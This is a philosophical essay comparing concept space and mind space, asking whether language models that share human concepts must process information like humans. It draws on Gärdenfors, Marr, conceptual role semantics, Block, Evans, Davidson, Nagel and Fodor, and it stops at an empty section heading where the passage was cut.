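# Concept space and mind space: does sharing human concepts make a mind less alien?

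## What is the difference between a space of concepts and a space of minds?

Concept space and mind space are two ways of comparing minds. A system's concept space is the set of concepts available to it and the relations of similarity and inference among them. For most adults it includes "tree", "debt" and "betrayal", along with the knowledge that a debt is more like a promise than like a tree. Mind space is the set of all possible minds, which can differ not only in their concepts but also in memory, motives, design and processing (the steps by which a system gets from one internal state to the next). The two spaces come up together because of language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language model can talk about trees, debts and betrayal, often as sensibly as an educated person, which raises the question of whether it is a mind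 like a human one or could have human concepts and still work quite differently.

### What counts as a concept

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) treat it as fairly uncontroversial that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, and that categorisation, inference, memory, learning and decision-making all depend on them. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of thing a concept is, and three answers are relevant to comparing humans and machines.

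On one view, a concept is an ability. Having the concept "cat" means being able to tell cats from other things and to draw inferences from that, such as that this animal was once a kitten. The internal mechanism doesn't matter, so a person, a dog and a computer program could all have the concept even if they work differently inside. The ability also comes in degrees. A dog can tell cats from squirrels but presumably infers nothing about kittens.

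In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical account of concepts as a bridge between the symbolic tradition, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols, and the connectionist tradition, which models associations with artificial neural networks. Symbolic models handle similarity badly, and similarity is central to learning concepts, so Gärdenfors starts from "quality dimensions" such as size or brightness. Hernández Conde summarizes theories of this type in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*. Dimensions are the ways in which objects can differ, points are objects, regions are concepts, and objects are more similar the closer their points lie.

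Colour is the standard example. Its three dimensions are hue, saturation, which runs from grey to full intensity, and brightness, which runs from black to white. "Blue" is a region in that space. The dimensions are psychological and need not match the physics. Wavelength runs along a line from short to long, but hue forms a circle, with violet next to red. Learning can add a dimension. For example, small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass until they are about five. Gärdenfors also wanted the regions to be convex, which means that if two shades count as blue, every shade between them does as well. Hernández Conde argues that convexity should not be required and that a weaker condition might be enough.

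Researchers who look inside neural networks, the programs that underlie language models, needed a definition of a concept that does not depend on human experience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out how such networks compute, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge that an observer can identify across different contexts. Its example is the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river depending on the sentence, but the concept "financial institution" stays much the same wherever it occurs. A concept in this sense may be "a dog", "the colour red", or something for which humans have no word.

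Some cases fit one definition better than the other. Suppose a network's internal numbers reliably indicate that a sentence is in the past tense, but nothing the network does depends on this information. The network arguably has a reusable unit of information, but no ability. (Barez and colleagues use a stricter term, "feature", for an internal structure that also affects the network's behaviour.) Or suppose a program identifies cats correctly using many special rules, such as one for whiskers and another for animals asleep on sofas. It has much of the ability, but no single unit that it reuses.

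Combining the useful parts of these definitions, a concept can be defined as a reusable unit of thought that a system uses to sort things and draw inferences about them. The geometry of a concept space represents how similar concepts are. It represents inferential relations less well, since a debt implies a creditor whatever the distance between the two concepts.

### What a mind is, and how minds can differ

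The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from the computer scientist and philosopher Aaron Sloman. Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, argued against looking for one line between things with minds and things without. His central claim was that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy", but has many discontinuities and "not two but many extremes" (quoted in Ball, 2022, *The Book of Minds*). Sloman wanted to survey what different minds can do, including internal behaviour such as recognising a face or solving a problem, and then explain what enables them to do it. The survey would include infants, chimpanzees, mice and machines, and two identical computers could occupy different places in the space if they ran different programs. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, adds extraterrestrial minds and minds that evolution could have produced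 but never did.

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) made the idea more formal by treating every mind as software. If an accurate simulation of a human or animal mind is possible, then that mind is a program, which is a string of binary digits and therefore a number. Mind space is then the set of programs that show intelligence when run. This set is infinite, because copying a mind whose favourite number is N and changing the copy's favourite number to N + 1 produces a mind with different knowledge, which counts as a different mind, and this can be repeated forever.

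The proof is sound if one accepts that way of counting, but it shows less than it seems to. An endless row of minds that differ only in their favourite number is hardly a varied population. To learn how varied mind space is, one has to look at the respects in which minds can differ, and here Yampolskiy's survey is more useful. Leaving concepts aside, it includes:

- origin: evolution, deliberate design, or a copy of an existing mind
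- knowledge, which separates even identical twins, and which a mind may start with or have to acquire
- embodiment: which sensors and limbs the mind controls, and whether its surroundings are physical or simulated
- speed, since the same program with a delay after every step is a slower mind
- computing resources: a mind with unlimited resources could try every possible solution, while a real one has to rely on shortcuts
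- goals, of which a mind may have one, several in order of priority, a randomly changing set, or none
- whether the mind can examine and improve its own design
- consciousness and free will, for which nobody has a definitive test

Some of these capacities occur together in humans but need not in other minds. Shanahan imagines a machine that is clearly aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer.

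The word "space" is used more loosely for minds than for concepts. In Gärdenfors's theory, a space of concepts has dimensions and distances. Some people have proposed a space of minds with an axis for every ability, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's map, which Yampolskiy quotes, puts all humans in a tiny circle in one corner, but there is no agreed measure of distance between minds. So calling two systems "close together in mind space" has no definite meaning unless we say in what respect they are close.

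### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to keep some of these respects apart. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, explain it with his example of bird flight. One explanation of flight deals with aerodynamics and the way a wing generates lift. Another deals with feathers, muscles and bones. Both are correct, and they answer different questions. For minds Marr distinguished three levels:

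- the computational level: what problem the system solves, and what an ideal solution would be
- the algorithmic level: by what steps the system reaches or approximates that solution, and with what representations
- the implementation level: in what material those steps take place, whether nerve cells or silicon

Processing belongs on the algorithmic level, but concepts can belong on either of two levels. A concept can be a distinction that the task requires, which puts it on the computational level and fits the ability definition. It can also be a stored item that the algorithm works on, which puts it on the algorithmic level and better fits the definition by Barez and colleagues. One can read Gärdenfors's regions as a summary of how people judge similarity or as a claim about how a mind stores what it knows. Saying that two systems share a concept may therefore mean only that they draw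 the same distinction, or it may mean that they represent it similarly, which is a stronger claim that does not follow from the first.

Griffiths and colleagues similarly warn that when people reason in accordance with logic, there may be nothing in their heads that applies the rules of logic. Logic may only describe the right answers to the problem, and a quite different mechanism may get close to them. They think modern neural networks make this more than a theoretical worry, because these networks now combine familiar ideas in new ways and produce novel sentences. Cognitive scientists had long taken such behaviour as evidence that human minds process symbols, but it is consistent with more than one algorithm.

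In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman similarly separates requirements (what a mind has to be able to do in its niche) from designs (how it does it). He also points out that a program's designer can describe internal states that an outside observer may be unable to identify from the program's behaviour.

### How a neural network works

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their links, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A single unit with two inputs, x and y, and weights of +1 and −1 is about the smallest network in which one could look for the concept "larger than". Its output is max(0, x − y), which is positive exactly when x is larger than y. For example, it outputs 3 for inputs of 7 and 4, and 0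 for inputs of 4 and 7.

Networks arrange their units in layers, and each layer works on the numbers that earlier layers produced. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every position in the text has a running list of numbers, and each layer adds to it:

new list = old list + attention output + perceptron output

The attention part mainly moves information from one position in the text to another, so that "river" can affect how the network handles "bank". The perceptron part transforms the information at each position separately.

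An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the network holds at one layer while it processes an input. Because of attention, the activation for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Researchers usually look for concepts in activations, often as directions in the space of these vectors.

Training sets a language model's weights. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. For a large model, this is repeated over trillions of tokens. Engineers do not write any concepts into this procedure. As Barez and colleagues put it, they specify how models learn and not what they learn. Correct outputs do not show what a model has learned either,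 because two models that give the same output for every input may compute it in radically different ways, one with features that generalise and the other with brittle shortcuts.

### Two machines that sort cards

For example, two machines have to sort eight numbered cards from lowest to highest. Each has a single concept, "larger than", and can apply it using the unit with weights +1 and −1, so that the two machines match as closely as possible.

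One machine sorts by insertion. It keeps a sorted row, takes the next card, and compares it with the cards in the row, starting with the highest, until it finds the right place. The second card needs at most one comparison, the third at most two, and so on up to seven for the eighth, so sorting eight cards takes at most 28 comparisons.

The other machine sorts by merging. It first puts the cards into four sorted pairs, using one comparison for each pair. It then merges the pairs into two sorted groups of four by repeatedly comparing the lowest remaining card in each of two piles and taking the lower one. Each of these merges takes at most three comparisons. Merging the two groups of four takes at most seven more, so the maximum is 4 + 6 + 7 = 17.

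Give both machines the cards in reverse order. The dots separate groups of cards:

| Comparisons so far | Insertion machine | Merging machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 |
| 6 | 5 6 7 8 · 4 3 2 1 | 5 6 7 8 · 3 4 · 1 2 |
| 10 | 4 5 6 7 8 · 3 2 1 | 1 2 · 5 6 7 8 · 3 4 |
| 15 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 · 2 1 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 (finished at 12) |
| 28 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |

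The finished piles are identical, but someone who stopped both machines after ten comparisons could tell them apart. The insertion machine would have the five highest cards in order and would not have touched the 1, while the merging machine would already have the 1 and the 2 in their final places. Timing also distinguishes them, although neither machine is faster on every deck. If the cards are already in order, insertion needs 7 comparisons and merging needs 12.

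The machines are the same at Marr's computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. The implementation could vary independently, since a clerk with a table could carry out either procedure by hand. Yampolskiy suggests a test by which two minds understand each other if they produce similar outputs from the same inputs. A weakness of this test is that these two machines would pass it despite using different algorithms. Griffiths and colleagues want researchers to compare humans and networks on error patterns and reaction times as well as accuracy. Stopping the machines early and counting their comparisons does roughly the same thing.

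Machines can also use different concepts and produce the same result. A third machine might have eight numbered trays and drop each card into the tray with the same number. It would produce the same pile without checking whether one card is larger than another.

All this concerns machines with at most one concept, doing a task with one right answer. A mind with many thousands of connected concepts may have much less freedom in how it uses them, but we can't tell from the cards whether it does.

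### Three ways of being alien

People often call AI systems alien, meaning unlike humans. Ball (2026), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, objects to taking the human mind as the standard for all others. That seems right as an objection to ranking minds. But asking whether language models are alien means comparing them with humans, so the human case has to be the reference point. Anyone making the comparison also has to say which thing is alien.

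A system has alien concepts if it sorts the world by distinctions that humans do not draw. It has alien processing if it gets from one state to the next by steps unlike those in a human mind, whatever concepts it uses. Alien motives are separate from both and concern what the system is disposed to bring about. The merging machine could sort the cards from highest to lowest instead, which would change its aim but not its concept or the kind of steps it takes. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Yampolskiy cites, makes the more general claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goals.

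If a language model talks sensibly about betrayal, that is some evidence about its concepts, at least on the ability definition. It is much weaker evidence about the steps that produced the words, and hardly any evidence about the model's motives. A con artist needs the concept of betrayal at least as much as the victim does, so understanding betrayal is compatible with any attitude towards it.

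## Does sharing concepts limit how a mind can work?

The example of the card-sorting machines did not settle how much freedom a mind with thousands of connected concepts has in using them. The answer depends partly on facts about brains and networks, and partly on the purely logical question of whether two minds with the same concepts must process information in the same way.

### Ten concepts and the ways to think with them

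A simple count suggests that sharing concepts need not limit how a mind can work. Suppose a mind has only ten concepts, such as "cat", "animal" and "dangerous", and judges whether each one applies to the thing in front of it. With ten yes-or-no judgements, the mind can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states.

The mind also needs a rule for getting from one state to the next. Suppose the rule gives every state exactly one successor, which can be any of the 1,024 states, including the same one again. There are 1,024 choices for the first state, 1,024 for the second, and so on through all of them, which makes

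1,024¹⁰²⁴ = 2¹⁰²⁴⁰ ≈ 10³⁰⁸²

possible rules. (A mind with two concepts would have 4 states and 4⁴ = 256 rules, few enough to write out.) All these minds have the same ten concepts, at least if having a concept is no more than being able to make the judgement, and no two of them think in quite the same way.

The number is too low in some respects, because it leaves out memory, new information from the senses and degrees of confidence, and includes only one mind where two follow the same rule by different internal steps. But it also includes a great many systems that are hardly minds. Under a rule picked at random, a mind goes from "cat" to "animal" about half the time, which is no better than chance. We can label one of its ten switches "cat", but several philosophers would say that it lacks the concept of a cat if nothing sensible ever follows from that switch. Their reason is the best reply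 to the counting argument.

### If inferences make the concept

Conceptual role semantics is the view that a word or thought gets its content from the part it plays in its user's thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of "vixen". Someone with this concept is prepared to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". A device that merely lights up in front of red objects lacks the concept "red", because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that a red thing isn't blue. The philosopher Ned Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds that the role includes the effects a thought would have in situations that never arise. So the theory applies to the whole rule, including states that the mind never enters.

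If this is right, two minds that share a concept also share some processing. The small mind with two concepts, "cat" and "animal", judges "cat" in two of its four states. If it has to infer "animal" from "cat", each of those two states has only two permitted successors instead of four, which leaves 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 of the 256 rules. In the mind with ten concepts, the same inference halves the number of permitted successors in 512 states. This divides the number of rules by 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, and leaves about 10²⁹²⁸.

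| What the shared concepts fix | Rules left (about) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10³⁰⁸² |
| The inference from "cat" to "animal" | 10²⁹²⁸ |
| The entire next state, for half of the states | 10¹⁵⁴¹ |
| Nine of the ten next judgements, for every state | 10³⁰⁸ |
| The entire next state, for every state | 1 |

The third row already requires far more than most conceptual role theories do. For example, everyone who judges something to be a cat would need to have the same next thought in all ten respects. Even then there would be 10¹⁵⁴¹ ways to think. So the reply shows that shared concepts rule out some ways of thinking, but not that they leave anything close to a single one.

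How much a shared concept limits the way a mind works also depends on what a conceptual role is, which theorists disagree about. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects of herring that matter to human dining. A conceptual role similarly includes only the causal relations involved in inference, decision-making and the like. If you take longer than I do to reason from one thought to another, we needn't mean different things by them. Block therefore deliberately leaves much of the processing out of the concept, so two minds could share every inference about tigers and still differ in speed, memory and how they carry out each inference.

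Gilbert Harman thought a concept's role involves more than inference. In a passage reproduced in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he includes its role in perception and in practical reasoning that leads to action, along with relations to things in the outside world. Sharing a concept in this sense constrains what prompts a mind to apply it and what the mind then does, as well as what it infers.

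In Robert Brandom's normative version, having a concept means grasping which inferences one ought to make, and people often fail to make them. A shared concept determines which inferences count as mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone avoids them. Sharing concepts would therefore rank the rules in the table as better or worse but eliminate few of them. But a mind that got nearly everything wrong could hardly have grasped which inferences it ought to make.

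A more basic problem is deciding which inferences belong to a concept. Block imagines one person who infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another who doesn't. Do they have the same concept? What if they disagree about whether a tiger is an animal? If every inference counts, almost nobody shares a concept with anybody else, because no two people have all the same beliefs, and a person's concepts change whenever they learn something. If only definitional inferences count, people can share concepts, but the concepts include very little. Block points out that "cat" and "dog" would then be the same concept, since no definition includes that cats probably purr.

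His own suggestion is to ask how similar two meanings are, rather than whether they are the same. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore found this circular, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To measure how similar two people's understanding is, we would count the inferences they share. But two inferences are the same only if they contain the same concepts, so we would first have to know whether the concepts are the same, which is what we wanted to find out.

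The more inferences a concept includes, the more sharing it tells us about processing, but the fewer minds share it. I think this trade-off is the main weakness of the reply, even if one accepts the theory behind it. On the strictest version of the theory, we would have to check what two minds infer before we could say that they share a concept, so we couldn't use the shared concept to predict what they infer.

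Timothy Williamson raised a different objection, about insulting words. On a conceptual role theory, the meaning of "Boche", an old insult for Germans, might consist in inferring "Boche" from "German" and "cruel" from "Boche". Most people would refuse to make either inference, yet they understand the word, which is why they find it offensive. A defender of the theory could say that these people at least know which inferences the insulters make. That may be true, but two people have much less in common if one only knows about an inference than if both make it.

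### If they do not

Fodor rejected all versions of conceptual role semantics and held an atomist theory. *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content* defines atomism as the thesis that a concept's relations to other concepts, whether inferential or part-whole, play no role in making it the concept it is.

Something must make a concept a concept of cats rather than of prime numbers. According to *The Concept Concept* (2000), a review of Fodor's book *Concepts*, Fodor thought that lawlike connections between the mind and things in the world do this. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, quotes the accompanying account of what it is to have a concept, on which having the concept "table" is being able to think about tables as such.

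On this theory, minds that share ten concepts could still follow any of the 10³⁰⁸² rules. A mind that draws nonsensical conclusions from "cat" still has the concept but reasons badly with it. Sharing the concept means only that both minds have a connection to cats, and each may draw any conclusions about them or none.

Critics of theories like Fodor's think that such a connection isn't enough, because the device that lights up in front of red things has one too. A second problem is that someone can believe that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does, although they are the same substance, so the thought must involve more than a connection to the substance. Mölder (1999), in *Informational Atomism versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts*, objects that Fodor's account leaves out this kind of difference, and judges his arguments against inferential role theories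 inconclusive.

Two minds could also have the same processing but different concepts, because they are connected to different things in the world. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which people there call "water", is a different substance. An Earthling and their double on this planet could be alike in everything that happens inside their heads, but their "water" concepts would differ if what a concept refers to helps determine which concept it is. Block agrees that there is a difference, but he keeps the concept's inner role as a separate factor in meaning, because it explains why both of them would jump into a swimming pool if their trousers caught fire.

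### Block's Martians and his table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block gives a better illustration of alien processing than rules chosen at random. He imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as we do. We learn each other's languages, trade, write for each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Then psychologists from both planets compare notes and find that the mechanisms underlying human and Martian behavior are very different.

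Block describes the difference as a series of engineering choices. For example, a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences could store them in English and use rules of inference that work on English. Or it could first translate them into an artificial language in which every sentence shows its logical form, which simplifies the rules but adds the work of translation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent because their minds reflect different choices. They also seem to share our concepts, on both Block's theory and Fodor's, since they draw the same conclusions about the same things.

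In the same paper Block describes a machine that is meant to hold a typed conversation of up to an hour, and that he considers completely unintelligent. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour, so a very large and clever team with a very large grant could in principle list all those in which one side's contributions make sense. The team might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on.

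The machine gives a sensible answer to whatever one types. Block nevertheless says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation started. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and that no behaviour or capacity for behaviour is enough by itself to make a system intelligent.

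One objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block starts from George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, the machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that a merely possible machine is enough to refute such a claim.

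Daniel Dennett, who responded to an early version of the paper at a conference in 1978, proposed a repair that defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers without an exponential explosion, in which every additional step multiplies the resources needed. Block takes this as a concession because it is a condition on internal processing. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until the conversation ends, a cut-down version of his machine might pass, but if it must avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail.

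*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processes. If so, the machine doesn't behave just like an intelligent speaker after all. For example, it can't discuss anything that happened after the recordings were made. Block replies that a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years would be no less intelligent for it. That answers the point about news, but the general worry is fair, because it is hard to check that a machine described as behaving identically to an intelligent speaker would do so.

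I think Block is right about the machine's intelligence, but his example is less useful for the question about concepts, because the machine has no reusable unit of thought. A conversation about a sleeping cat and one about a hungry cat are separate recordings that happen to contain the same three letters, "cat". The Martians are a better example of shared concepts with different processing.

### A minimal demand on any thinker

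Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), helps to explain what the table machine lacks. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a concept of, and that b is F, for every other thing b they can think about. Someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is hungry can therefore also think that Ann is hungry and that Bob is tall. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as a hungry number.

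The idea behind this is that a thought uses separable abilities, such as the abilities to think of Ann and to think of something as tall. Someone who can think of five people and five properties has ten abilities, which provide 25 thoughts. With a thousand of each, two thousand abilities provide a million thoughts. The mental symbols described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts are one way to meet the requirement. If the belief that Dave is taller than Cathy consists of the symbols DAVE, TALLER and CATHY in that order, then swapping DAVE and CATHY produces the belief that Cathy is taller than Dave.

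The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar pattern in language, where people who understand a sentence of the form "a is related to b" typically also understand "b is related to a". This describes what is usually true of speakers, whereas Evans meant his constraint as a condition for having concepts at all.

The table machine can type all these sentences, but it doesn't use any separable ability to produce them. If we erased the recordings in which Dave is tall, those in which Cathy is tall would still work, but a person who lost the concept "tall" would lose both thoughts.

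Atomists probably have to accept something like this too. *Lessons in Mentalese*, a review of Fodor's book in Times Higher Education, argues that a mental symbol can't stand for a property unless it can combine with other symbols to express something, so nobody could have just one concept. (Mentalese is Fodor's supposed language of thought.) A critic might still find Evans too strict about animals. A dog may be able to expect a cat to run but not to think most other things about it, and on Evans's view the dog would then have something less than the concept "cat".

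Sharing concepts does limit how a mind can work. The mind must have abilities it can recombine, so it can't be a pure table of answers. But this constraint concerns which thoughts the mind can have and places almost no limit on their order. The mind with ten concepts must be able to form every combination that makes sense, but many different rules could determine which thought comes next.

### Why the count is not a probability

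We can't conclude from the number of possible rules alone that a mind with our concepts almost certainly thinks in some other way. We also need to know how likely each rule is, and that depends on where minds come from. If all 10³⁰⁸² rules were equally likely, the chance that a mind's rule always led from "cat" to "animal" would be about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴, but some possibilities can be far more likely than others. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways to order a pack of 52 cards, yet new packs of the same brand usually come in the same order, because a machine at the factory puts them in it.

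The answer also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Somebody who listed just two, "thinks like a human" and "doesn't think like a human", and treated them as equally likely would get a probability of one half. Neither figure is evidence about an actual mind, because we would need to know which rules evolution or training favours, and we can't learn this by counting possibilities.

The count does refute the claim that minds with the same concepts *must* think alike, because one possible exception is enough, whether or not anyone ever encounters such a mind.

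### What one could infer about a Martian

Suppose we discover that the Martians have our concept "debt". What this tells us about them depends on the theory of concepts we accept:

- **Atomism:** they can think about debts as such. They may never have concluded that a person in debt owes anybody anything.
- **Block's theory:** they tend to infer from "she is in debt" that she owes somebody something, along with enough similar things for their concept to resemble ours. How they carry out these inferences is open.
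- **Harman's theory:** the concept also plays a similar part in how they perceive debts and in what they decide to do about them.
- **Brandom's theory:** a Martian who says that someone is in debt but owes nothing has made a mistake by Martian standards as well as ours. Martians may make this mistake all the time.

If Evans is right, on any of these theories a Martian that can think that a neighbour is in debt can also think that a bank is in debt, provided it has the concept of a bank. But we still couldn't tell whether the Martian reasons in its own language or translates everything into logic first.

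## Could a mind have concepts that humans cannot grasp?

Besides the concepts they share with us, Block's Martians might have some that we lack, and it isn't obvious whether we could learn them. In 1850 nobody had the concept "gene", but a good biologist of the time could have learned it in an afternoon from someone who had it. A missing concept, meaning one that no human has at present, is learnable if some human could acquire it with enough time and help, and otherwise unlearnable.

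Whether humans could grasp a concept depends largely on what counts as grasping it. Suppose a machine sorts molecules into two groups by a rule with 400 conditions. Given a printout of the rule and enough time, a chemist could work out which group a molecule belongs to. But she couldn't keep the rule in mind, and she couldn't infer anything else about a molecule from its group. Having a concept involves both sorting and inference, so she would have at most half of what it takes.

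### Davidson on untranslatable languages

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that we can make no sense of a set of concepts totally different from our own. By a conceptual scheme he meant roughly a community's whole concept space. He held that people share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other, so a totally alien scheme would belong to speakers whose language we could not translate at all.

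Philosophers who believed in rival schemes usually said that a scheme organises the world, or that it fits our experience. Davidson thought neither idea helps. Organising requires several separate things to organise, such as the shoes and shirts in a wardrobe. A language that sorts shoes and shirts has words for them, and we could translate those words. As for fitting, a theory that fits all the evidence there will ever be is simply a true theory. A totally alien scheme would therefore be a language whose sentences are mostly true but which nobody can translate into ours.

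Davidson's next step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to entail statements like this one for every sentence:

"La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the sentence on the left. Davidson took this to be our best account of truth, and it relies on translation. If he was right, we have no concept of truth that we could apply to a language we could never translate.

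Davidson also considered whether we could identify an untranslatable language indirectly. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had understood their word for "translating".

Partial failure, where we can translate most of a language but not all of it, needs a separate argument. An interpreter starts with little more than the sentences a stranger accepts as true, and to work out what they mean, has to assume that the stranger is right about most things. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the handsome yawl. These two kinds of sailing boat differ in the position of the smaller mast, so he may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what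 you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and the boat is close, the second explanation is more plausible, but we could always describe the difference either way by adjusting other parts of our interpretation. Davidson concluded that there is no clear line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. He did not conclude that everyone shares one scheme, because if we can't say that schemes differ, we can't say that they are the same.

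This works well for ketches and yawls, since both speakers can see the boat and either could explain the difference in a minute. It is less convincing for "gene". A modern biologist and one from 1850 agree about peas, parents and offspring, but the modern one also has a concept the other lacks. It would be odd to describe this as just a difference in beliefs about something they both have in mind. Davidson's argument still implies that the two must share a great deal before either can identify what the other lacks.

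### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson had confused what we can conceive of with what there could be. People with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem in logic. Nagel asked us to imagine a world where everyone is like this. Maxwell's equations would still be true there, although nobody could understand them.

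Suppose one of these people wonders whether there are facts that none of them could ever conceive of. Another, reasoning as Davidson does, replies that the question is meaningless because their only idea of truth applies to sentences they can translate. We know that there are such facts. But Davidson makes the same argument to us, and there could be beings who are related to us as we are to these people.

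Nagel argues that the first speaker can talk about facts he can't conceive of, because this requires only very general concepts, such as "everything that exists". These let the speaker think that some of what exists is beyond him, without thinking of any particular instance. In the same way, I can believe that there are people I'll never hear of.

A defender of Davidson can point out that the nine-year-olds' language translates easily into part of ours. They have "rain", "mother" and "unfair", so translation fails only partially, and the argument against total failure survives. That seems correct, but the defender must then accept the more important point, that a mind could share nearly all our everyday concepts and have others that no human could learn. Nagel's example also shows that translation can work in only one direction, since the nine-year-olds can't say everything that we can.

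### Reasons to expect a limit

Nagel's argument allows for concepts that humans can't learn, and Jerry Fodor thought we should expect them. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he started from the common view that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it. To learn "bachelor", for example, a child might guess that bachelors are unmarried men and check whether adults use the word that way. But the child can make this guess only if they already have the concepts "unmarried" and "man". This kind of learning only combines concepts the learner already has, so the simplest concepts must be innate.

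If that is right, we can never have a thought that requires a simple concept outside our initial stock. Fodor drew this conclusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and called this kind of limit "epistemic boundedness". He thought every mind has such limits, because every mind's make-up restricts the hypotheses it can consider.

The weak point in Fodor's argument is its account of learning. A neural network learns through small changes to its weights, without first stating a hypothesis. If brains learn partly this way too, people can acquire concepts that they couldn't have expressed beforehand. There would probably still be a limit on which concepts people can learn, since a brain has a certain size and structure, but we couldn't use Fodor's argument to locate it.

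Colin McGinn (1989) suggested in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* that humans can't grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property, as monkeys are closed to the property of being an electron. We are aware of consciousness only through introspection and of the brain only through the senses, and he thought that neither could lead us to a concept that connects the two.

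Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with monkeys fails because a monkey can't understand even the question of what electrons are, whereas we understand the question about consciousness. This difference makes McGinn's example less persuasive, but it doesn't rule out unlearnable concepts in general, since we wouldn't expect to be able to list questions that we can't understand.

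### Unfamiliar structures and extra dimensions

All these examples involve a language much like ours with some words missing. In *Alien Structure* (2024), Matti Eklund asks whether there could be languages with a radically different structure, and whether such a language might describe reality better than ours. A typical English sentence, such as "Ann is tall", combines a name with a predicate. Adding the word "gene" to English doesn't change this structure. A language with an alien structure would have no names or predicates and would build its sentences from other kinds of expressions.

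P. F. Strawson's "feature-placing" sentences are a very mild step toward an alien structure of thought. In "It is raining", "it" doesn't name anything that is doing the raining. We can imagine speakers who say everything this way and report that it is treeing over there. Their sentences are still easy to translate, and the same difficulty arises for any example of alien structure explained in English, because the explanation shows that English can convey it. Such speakers still matter for Evans's generality constraint, which is about thoughts of the form "a is F" and would need restating for a mind whose thoughts don't have that form.

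In *The problem of alien concepts*, part of a 2015 series of LessWrong posts about AI, Kaj Sotala considered a less exotic kind of alien concept. He treated concepts as regions in a space, much as Gärdenfors does, and asked what happens to them when the space gains a dimension. Before aircraft existed, a landowner could keep people off the land without deciding how far up the property extended. Aircraft made height relevant, and "trespass" no longer had a definite boundary. In Sotala's other example, an inhabitant of a flat world must stay out of a certain rectangle and then discovers that space has three dimensions. It is then unclear whether the ban covers the region above the rectangle.

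In a further post, *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, Sotala suggested that the answer depends on what the old concept was for. If the landowner mainly wanted undisturbed livestock, low flights are a problem but satellites aren't. Humans have extended concepts like this many times, so adding a dimension doesn't by itself make a concept unlearnable. A concept that required us to weigh several hundred unfamiliar dimensions at once would be much harder to learn, and might leave us in the position of the chemist with the printout.

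### Human concepts in a machine that never saw a human game

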